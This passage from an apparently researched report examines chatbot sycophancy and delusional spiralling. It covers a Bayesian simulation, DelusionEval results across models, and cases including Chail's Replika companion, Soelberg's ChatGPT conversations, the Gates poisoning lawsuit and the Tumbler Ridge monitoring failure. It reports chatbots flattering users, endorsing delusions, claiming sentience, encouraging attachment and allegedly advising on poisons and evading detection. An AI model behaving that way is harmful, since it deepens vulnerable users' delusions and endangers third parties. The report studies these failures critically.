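Milder cases may go unrecorded. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) suggest that the severe cases may be the most visible part of a wider range. They point to online communities, with an estimated membership in the thousands, that treat chatbot output about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation.

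*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to the same logs to estimate how delusional messages from each side affected later ones. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, whereas the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also had a strong and stable effect on its later ones, which tended to keep a delusion going. These are patterns in the order of messages, so they are consistent with a feedback loop but do not prove one.

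### A mathematical model of a spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether agreement alone could make a sensible person certain of something false. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If even this user becomes certain of something false, faulty reasoning cannot be the only explanation.

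In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous (H = 0) or safe (H = 1). In the simulation vaccines are safe, and the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. **The user gives an opinion.** She chooses it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. **The chatbot looks up two facts.** Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. An example of the latter is a true report of a severe allergic reaction. If vaccines were dangerous, the two chances would be the other way round.
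3. **The chatbot replies.** With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim, true or false, most increases the user's belief in the opinion she has just given. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
4. **The user updates her belief.** She applies Bayes' rule, P(H | reply) ∝ P(reply | H) × P(H). In other words, her new belief in each possibility is proportional to her old belief multiplied by how likely the reply would be if that possibility were true.

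At first, Chandra and colleagues assume that the user is naive and believes the chatbot to be impartial (π = 0).

### From 50% to 99% in twelve steps

The effect of one reply is easiest to see in odds. Suppose the chatbot reports something that points towards danger. The naive user thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe, so:

new odds of danger = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = old odds × 1.5

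A reply that points towards safety multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, which cancels one reply that points towards danger. If the odds start even, they therefore depend only on n, the number of replies pointing towards danger minus the number pointing towards safety. The odds of danger are 1.5ⁿ, and the probability is 1.5ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.5ⁿ).

| Net confirmations (n) | Odds of danger | Belief that vaccines are dangerous |
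|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 9 | 38.4 | 97.5% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief, because she might then act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination. Eleven net confirmations bring her to 98.9%, and a twelfth takes her past 99%.

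The chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said rather than steering her toward a particular belief. Each confirmation makes her more likely to repeat the opinion, which the chatbot can then confirm again. This process can just as easily make her certain of a true belief as a false one. In the simulations, users of a highly sycophantic chatbot split into two groups that were confident of opposite views.

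The result depends heavily on how strongly the person believes the claim at the start. Someone who begins only 1% sure that vaccines are dangerous needs 23 net confirmations to reach 99%, and at first would voice the idea only once in a hundred rounds. The model therefore explains how a doubt grows, which this report calls reinforcement, better than it explains where an outlandish idea comes from.

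### Why truthfulness is not enough

Chandra and colleagues tested whether it would help to stop the chatbot from making things up. Their chatbot could report only true facts, but it could still choose the more agreeable of two facts.

Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 0.6 probability of pointing towards safety. It can back her up unless both point that way, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot therefore confirms the false belief 1 − 0.36 = 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

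If she voiced the false belief in all 100 rounds, the truthful sycophant would on average give her 64 confirmations and 36 contradictions, a net 28 in favour of danger. The impartial chatbot would on average give her 40 confirmations and 60 contradictions, a net 20 in favour of safety. Both would draw on the same facts, and neither would lie.

The truth has an advantage because she does not always voice the false belief. When she says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot can find a supporting fact 84% of the time, so only 16% of its replies point towards danger. When she is about 71% sure of the false belief, roughly half of all replies point towards danger (0.71 × 64% + 0.29 × 16% ≈ 50%). The replies tend to weaken her false belief below that level and strengthen it above. Three net confirmations, which can happen by chance, are enough to raise her confidence in it from 50% to 77%.

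This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that a model limited to accurate claims could still raise real people's belief in a conspiracy theory.

### Results of the simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from π = 0 (impartial) to π = 1. At π = 0, naive users almost never spiralled into certainty about the wrong answer. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of them did, because the chatbot's replies then contain no information about the truth and users are equally likely to become certain of either answer.

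A simulated chatbot that made random false claims, regardless of the user's opinion, caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level of π above zero. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, and the effect was still significant at π = 0.1.

The researchers then gave the user a warning. This informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates both things at once:

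P(H, π | reply) ∝ P(reply | H, π) × P(H, π)

If the chatbot keeps agreeing with the user, she concludes that π, its level of sycophancy, is high and gives its agreement less weight. This awareness sharply cut the rate of spirals at every level of sycophancy. But a chatbot free to invent facts still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because the flattery became easy to spot.

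Among informed users, the truthful sycophantic chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invented facts, and its effect was significant when at least 20% of its responses were sycophantic (π ≥ 0.2). Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder for a wary user to detect. They cite another study's estimate that current models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time, but treat it as only a rough guide.

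According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that two real users also continued to spiral after they came to suspect their chatbot of sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

### What the model leaves out

The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. She cannot ask a doctor or a friend, or close the app and think. Real users can, although isolation may make some of these less likely. The simulated user also treats every reply as new, independent evidence, whereas a real person might notice that the chatbot is repeating itself.

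The model also leaves out loneliness, lack of sleep, mental illness and love for the chatbot, all of which could matter more than the belief calculations it includes. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people in these cases often show other symptoms that a model of belief does not explain, such as withdrawing from friends.

The researchers describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is debatable because real people, though they reason less well than the ideal user, may trust a chatbot less than the naive user, who takes every reply at face value. The simulations show that sycophancy is sufficient to cause a spiral under certain assumptions, but not how many real spirals it caused. The exact rates depend on numbers that the researchers chose because they seemed plausible.

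### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, because users often give good ratings to answers they agree with and spend more time with agreeable chatbots.

Even a small user preference for agreement can have a large effect on how a chatbot behaves. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 55% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. A model trained only to collect thumbs-ups would do best by agreeing every time. In practice, developers also reward accuracy and safety, which limits this tendency.

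The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows what can happen when that restraint weakens. Its training relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which record only how a user feels about one answer when they read it. A user whose false beliefs are growing stronger may like every reply, and the ratings won't show what happens to them a month later. The forum post *on chatgpt psychosis and llm sycophancy* describes the withdrawn version as so agreeable that it went along with people who were showing obvious psychotic delusions.

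But that update cannot explain most of what is in the 19 users' logs. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days, while the 11 dated logs each cover between 346 and 1,006 days. The ordinary versions of GPT-4o must have produced most of the sycophantic messages.

Sycophancy also has causes other than user ratings. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their small models was present before any preference training. Another likely cause is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has called a user's theory a breakthrough, further praise is a more likely continuation than a sudden reversal. This would help explain why Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots' earlier messages had such a lasting effect on their later ones.

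### Whether newer models behave better

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) turned the chat logs into a test for other models. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, taken from 18 of the users, in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours. The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers then replace that reply with the original chatbot's before continuing to the user's next message, so the tested model can't steer the conversation in a better direction. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

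The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of five behaviours. Lower is better in the first four columns and higher is better in the last.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Encouraged or helped with violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
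| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o and almost never endorsed a delusion. But GPT-4o had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on the first four measures, so progress has not been steady. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest no less often. Larger models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest almost three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20 encouraged or helped with violence about as often as the original chatbots had. OpenAI,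 Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

Comparing models with the first row makes them all look better than they should, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose the original chatbots' worst passages, and almost any second attempt would score lower. GPT-4o had written most of those passages, yet it endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of replies when they ran it again. That repeat run is a fairer baseline for newer models. The missing memory and system prompts may also have made the repeat run milder, in which case the test underestimates how often some chatbots endorse delusions in real use.

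The self-harm figures also need to be read with care. They count every reply in an excerpt, including replies to messages where the user may have changed the subject, so a model could respond well and still score below 100%. GPT-5.1's judgement is also not ideal evidence for GPT-5.4's lead, since both are OpenAI models.

Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, and found that it often excused the model's behaviour as creative writing or role-play. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's "inception". The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. It then replied to her that this was the mission it had been born for.

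Conversation length had a clearer effect. Moore and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with more of the earlier conversation included. After allowing for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. It also made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers added at most 400 messages, but the longest conversation in the original logs had 5,067.

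## Windsor Castle and Greenwich: violence by users whose chatbots agreed with them

Three cases involve an actual or alleged attack by someone whose chatbot had agreed with them, but some are better established than others. A British judge has ruled on the main facts about Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021. Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in Connecticut in 2025, but no court has decided what part ChatGPT played. In North Carolina, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

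### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Shortly after eight on Christmas morning 2021, a police officer saw Chail, aged 19, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle, masked and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when ordered to.

Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 to three offences, one under the Treason Act 1842. The judge, Nicholas Hilliard, heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him that October, and explained his findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). The remarks make it possible to put Chail's preparations and his chatbot conversations in chronological order.

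| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates a companion called Sarai |
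| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that he believes his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him that he could |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day. Sarai says it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

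Chail and Sarai exchanged thousands of sexually charged messages in those three weeks, according to the BBC's Durbin, Mackintosh and White (2023). The prosecutor read some of them to the court. When Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, it answered, "I'm impressed, you're different from the others", Gizmodo reports. He later asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it did not.

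He sometimes doubted the relationship. On 18 December he suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real.

Sarai did object to part of the plan, but the objections Hilliard describes were to Chail's death, not the Queen's. Chatbots in the 19 users' logs similarly discouraged self-harm far more often than violence.

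### When Chail decided to kill

Gizmodo Australia reported that prosecutors claimed Chail had not decided to act on his thoughts until he shared them with Sarai. The dates make this doubtful, because he bought the crossbow 23 days before he joined Replika, and the judge found that he had already applied for military jobs to get closer to his target.

In his journal, Chail traced the plan back even further, to his school days. But he may have rewritten parts of the journal to make a better story, and he later told a psychiatrist that his early accounts had exaggerated how long he had been planning. Hilliard relied instead on what Chail told the prosecution's psychiatrist in 2023, which dated the start of the plan to early 2021.

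The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost touch with reality. Two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had. Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought he was lonely, angry and absorbed in a fantasy that he could still tell from real life. But Blackwood and one of the Broadmoor doctors both thought the chatbot had probably influenced him. Blackwood thought its supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions, and the Broadmoor doctor thought that Chail, being lonely and suicidal, was especially vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Both opinions are tentative, but they carry some weight because the two men disagreed about his diagnosis.

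Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and that the psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest. Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic, so he still bore significant responsibility. Hilliard reduced each part of the sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder. After further reductions, mainly for the guilty pleas, he imposed nine years in custody and another five under supervision. Chail was to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison.

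The chatbot affected Chail's sentence only indirectly. Chail believed that through the app he was talking to an angel whom he would join after death, and Hilliard treated that belief as a symptom of Chail's illness. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement and did not try to measure its influence. He did not need to, because Replika was not a defendant.

### What Sarai may have changed

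Sarai reinforced an intention that Chail already had. It did not instigate the attack, and there is little sign that it assisted him. The nearest thing to assistance is a journal entry in which Chail wrote that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle, which was probably a guess.

Without Sarai, Chail would still have had the plan, the crossbow, the grievance and other encouragement. Since childhood he had seen or imagined three men and a woman, whom he described as angels, and he came to identify Sarai with the woman. He told Blackwood that the angels said he was on the right path. He would therefore probably have attempted something that winter anyway, though perhaps not on that day.

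The chatbot, Sarai, may have had more effect on Chail's willingness to die. He expected guards to shoot him, and fear of death might have stopped him. He told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor", and the chatbot had promised him this the night before.

Sarai, which had strengthened Chail's resolve, may also have helped to end the attack, without understanding what was at stake. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he had remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. He decided that he was not a killer and walked towards the officer. Chail had a reason to claim a change of heart, but Hilliard accepted that he had abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words.

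### Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT

Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Officials classified the deaths as homicide and suicide, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*.

Soelberg's problems began years before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. His mental health started to decline in 2018, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate. He and his wife divorced, he drank heavily and he showed suicidal behaviour. He also had several encounters with the police, including a charge of violating a protective order and an arrest for drunk driving in February 2025, Greenwich Free Press reports in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*.

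Some of Soelberg's conversations are public because he posted videos of himself scrolling through them. In these, Fortune (2025) reports, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had been chosen for a divine purpose. The videos are better evidence than a lawyer's summary because he made them before any lawsuit. But he presumably posted the messages that impressed him, so the videos may overstate how consistently ChatGPT agreed with him.

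The lawsuits also quote messages in which ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that he had survived ten assassination attempts and was "divinely protected", according to Futurism. In July 2025 the conversations turned to his mother, who was upset that he had switched off her printer because it blinked whenever he walked past. 860 AM The Answer, in *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, reports that the chatbot explained the blinking as surveillance by "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". Her estate alleges that ChatGPT also affirmed Soelberg's belief that Adams and a friend of hers had tried to drug him through his car's air vents.

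### What the two estates allege and what OpenAI answers

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its business partner Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that validated Soelberg's "paranoid delusions", helped direct them at his mother and never suggested he see a mental health professional.

Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal lawsuit against OpenAI on 29 December. In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, lawyers at Hagens Berman argue that ChatGPT "encouraged and convinced" him to kill his mother and himself. This claim goes further than the public messages, which show the chatbot endorsing his delusions but never discussing killing anyone.

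OpenAI's first response did not address whether the allegations were true. The company called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings, as WTOP reports in *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). It said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. It also listed wider access to crisis hotlines, the routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, and parental controls, which would not have helped Soelberg, who was 56. These product changes reveal little about how ChatGPT treated him.

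The most important conversations, from the days before the killing, are still missing. Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to give it the full chat history, and lawyers were still seeking those transcripts when 860 AM The Answer reported on the case. They might show Soelberg describing a plan and ChatGPT encouraging it, which would be far more serious than anything now public. They might equally show that the chatbot urged him to get help, or that he had stopped using it.

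### Reinforcing a belief about a particular person

On the public evidence, ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, but there is no evidence yet that it instigated or assisted with the killing. The exchange about the printer shows how a chatbot can contribute to violence without mentioning it. Soelberg had noticed something odd and was already suspicious. If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT gave him a technical-sounding explanation that made his mother's printer part of a surveillance operation. He may already have been paranoid, and the explanation may have given him a reason to direct that paranoia at her.

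Chail had chosen his target months before he used Replika, whereas Soelberg's conversations with his chatbot turned to his mother only weeks before he killed her. It is therefore more plausible in Soelberg's case that the chatbot affected who came to harm.

It is still far from proof. Soelberg's mental health had been declining for seven years, and paranoid people can easily come to suspect whoever they live with. He might have become convinced that his mother was spying on him even without the chatbot. According to Hagens Berman, he spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether those hours made him more isolated or filled time he already spent alone. The known facts fit both the feedback loop between user and chatbot described in the previous section and a worsening illness that would have led to the same result.

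A friend or chatbot that doubted the story about the printer might have prevented the deaths, but that would only show that ChatGPT missed a chance to do so. To show that ChatGPT caused the deaths, the estates would need evidence that Soelberg was less dangerous before the conversations, or would have been less dangerous without them.

### The Gates lawsuit in North Carolina

On 5 November 2026, James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions about him and then helped her plan to poison him. His wife, Cheryl Gates, is not a party to any criminal case, and no court has found that she tried to harm him.

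Police arrested her on 10 October 2025 on charges including attempted murder and contaminating food or drink, the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department announced in *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025). In a sworn statement quoted in NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025), investigators said she had used ChatGPT between July and September to research lethal and incapacitating drug combinations. They had seized medicines and equipment from her workspace at home. Her husband told them he had been incapacitated twice, but he had not sought medical treatment either time.

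That gap helped end the prosecution. In April 2026, prosecutors dropped the attempted murder and contamination charges because they could not prove an "overt act", meaning an actual step towards the crime. Investigators had not preserved physical evidence or medical records, according to 99.7 The Fox's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). Tom's Guide, in *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, counted this as the tenth homicide that people had accused ChatGPT of abetting, although James Gates is alive.

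He alleges that his wife first used ChatGPT for work and household questions and later confided in it about their marriage. According to his complaint, quoted in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, the chatbot became "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and planning to leave her and the children with nothing. He says it then answered questions about poisons, calculated doses, suggested how to avoid detection and named local shops. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claim that it produced a "personalized plan" for murder.

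Cheryl Gates had allegedly told the chatbot that she was afraid of being poisoned herself. A screenshot filed with the complaint reportedly shows that when she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, the chatbot replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Her husband also says that in September 2025 he found a handwritten note that listed substances, some marked "lethal", with a reminder to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT.

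The police began investigating after James Gates took them the note. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police for their investigation.

### How far the allegations go

If the screenshots are genuine and complete, ChatGPT provided assistance, whether or not anyone was poisoned, and was much more directly involved than the public messages show in Soelberg's case. James Gates also alleges reinforcement, saying the chatbot fed his wife's mistrust. He alleges that it "encouraged" and "planned" the attempt on his life, which might amount to instigation. In the exchanges reported so far, however, his wife raised the subject of poison and the chatbot answered.

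The allegation of delusion needs particular caution because it comes from the husband she allegedly feared, while their marriage was breaking down, and no court has decided whether her fears were unfounded. If her fears were reasonable, the chatbot was not reinforcing a delusion by taking them seriously, though it may still have been wrong to answer the questions that followed.

She could probably have found much of the general information without ChatGPT, and investigators said she had used other online tools too. Answers tailored to her circumstances would have been harder to replace. A search engine might have returned the same facts about autopsies, but without any assurance that she had good reason to ask. Such assurance might matter to someone who is still hesitating. The criminal case never established what she intended and did, so we don't know whether it had any effect on her.

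### A companion persona and a general assistant

Chail went to Replika for a companion, and his chatbot, Sarai, behaved like a girlfriend from the start. A week after he joined, it suggested romantic role play. Its approval mattered to him because he thought it loved him, and it offered him affection and a reunion after death. It could offer almost no practical help, since a chatbot of 2021 could not have produced a competent plan even if he had asked for one.

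ChatGPT's agreement carried a different sort of authority because it sounded like technical expertise. Soelberg did not need to love the chatbot to be impressed by a phrase like "behavior mapping". People use a general assistant because it is often right about technical matters, and they may still trust it when it is wrong about a printer. It is also built to answer practical questions, which increases the risk that it will help a user plan violence. If the allegations in the Gates case are true, a service that had helped with work and parenting also helped with a poisoning plan.

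According to the lawsuit by Adams's estate, Soelberg and ChatGPT also professed love for each other, and the chatbot told him that he had awakened it into consciousness. Someone who joins a companion app knows they are looking for a relationship, but a relationship with an assistant can develop gradually out of ordinary use, and the company may have no safeguards designed for it.

A lawsuit over Google's Gemini, another general assistant, makes a more extreme allegation. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the claim that Gemini sent Jonathan Gavalas to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. He did not carry it out, and later died. If the claim is true, Gemini instigated the plan after taking on the role of a companion. Nobody has shown instigation by a chatbot in the cases of Chail, Soelberg or Gates.

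These cases cannot show which kind of chatbot is more dangerous. Sarai was both a companion and a much weaker model than GPT-4o, and Chail and Soelberg differed in age, illness and circumstances. A fair comparison would give similar users the same model with and without a romantic persona.

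## Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge: chatbots used before mass shootings

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and an 18-year-old killed eight in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Both had used ChatGPT. The lawsuits over these shootings are less about persuasion than those in the previous section. The plaintiffs mainly say that the chatbot helped or encouraged someone already drawn to violence, and that OpenAI failed to warn anyone. The failure-to-warn claim could hold even if every reply was harmless, because the company may have seen enough in the user's own messages to justify calling the police.

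### The Florida State University lawsuits

Reese Gourley, who was injured in the Florida State University shooting on 17 April 2025, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. She claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of a man who died in the shooting makes the same claim, and has told a federal court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

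OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company mainly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Those arguments are a stronger defense against the charge that OpenAI failed to warn than against the charge that it helped the gunman. No employee sees most of what ChatGPT writes, so OpenAI may have known nothing about the plan while its chatbot gave the gunman useful answers.

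The gunman's chat logs are relevant to both charges. If he told ChatGPT what he intended, OpenAI's systems had something to detect. It is much harder to argue that anyone should have recognised a plan if he asked separate factual questions, each with an innocent use. Hindsight makes this difficult to judge, because the questions form an obvious pattern when read together after a shooting.

### Tumbler Ridge, from the first flag to the lawsuits

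In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for what The Tyee (2026) describes as scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI closed the account that month, but decided that it showed no "credible and imminent planning" and told nobody.

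How OpenAI reached that decision is in dispute. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and that the company's leaders refused. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, says the province counts Altman among those leaders. The province's evidence is what OpenAI whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal.

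Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but says it discovered this account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The students were 12 and 13 years old.

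Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI executives in Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. By late March, Altman had promised that OpenAI would report threats directly to the RCMP and review accounts it had flagged. He also agreed to apologise. In a letter to the community, he wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not reported the account, according to oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that draws on CBS News.

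Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California. On 2 September 2026, a Vancouver law firm announced 30 more on behalf of students and staff, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims.

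The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages to help pay for the town's recovery, including a new school. It also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

By then OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm lawsuits, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Most of them probably stem from a single shooting, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of separate incidents.

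### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI acknowledges the flag, the review, the ban, the second account and the decision not to call the police. O'Leary also wrote that the company would report the same account under its current criteria. This is a significant concession, but it does not prove that the earlier decision was negligent.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked the company for the exact date. If the change did come first, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but did not apply it to its record of her account. Altman's later promise to review old flags suggests that nobody had systematically rechecked them.

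The family of a critically wounded child alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as her confidant, and that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of her long-range planning, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

The public cannot check these claims because the conversations are still secret. Weichel reports that OpenAI gave the police details of the second account but refused the province's request for the chat history. Like Soelberg's missing conversations, the messages could strengthen or weaken the case against ChatGPT. For example, Van Rootselaar may have presented the violence as fiction. On the public evidence, the case against the company's decision is much stronger than the case against its chatbot.

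The province argues in its filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but the call would have come about eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what officers found and what they could lawfully do about it. OpenAI wants the families' cases heard in British Columbia, partly because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Those institutions also matter to the question of cause, because a report to the police helps only if someone can act on it.

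### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for threats. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include blocklists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless) and reasoning models.

When a tool flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it and the messages around it, and considers any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or escalate the case. OpenAI closes accounts for serious breaches, and users can appeal.

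OpenAI staff investigate a small number of cases in more detail, rating the overall risk against set criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It does not report most bans for violence to the police.

The wording of this test has barely changed since the Tumbler Ridge decision, but OpenAI says it has changed the evidence needed to meet it. Reviewers can now find an imminent risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. This is sensible, since someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot all three. The change also gives reviewers more discretion, and the published description does not explain how they should use it.

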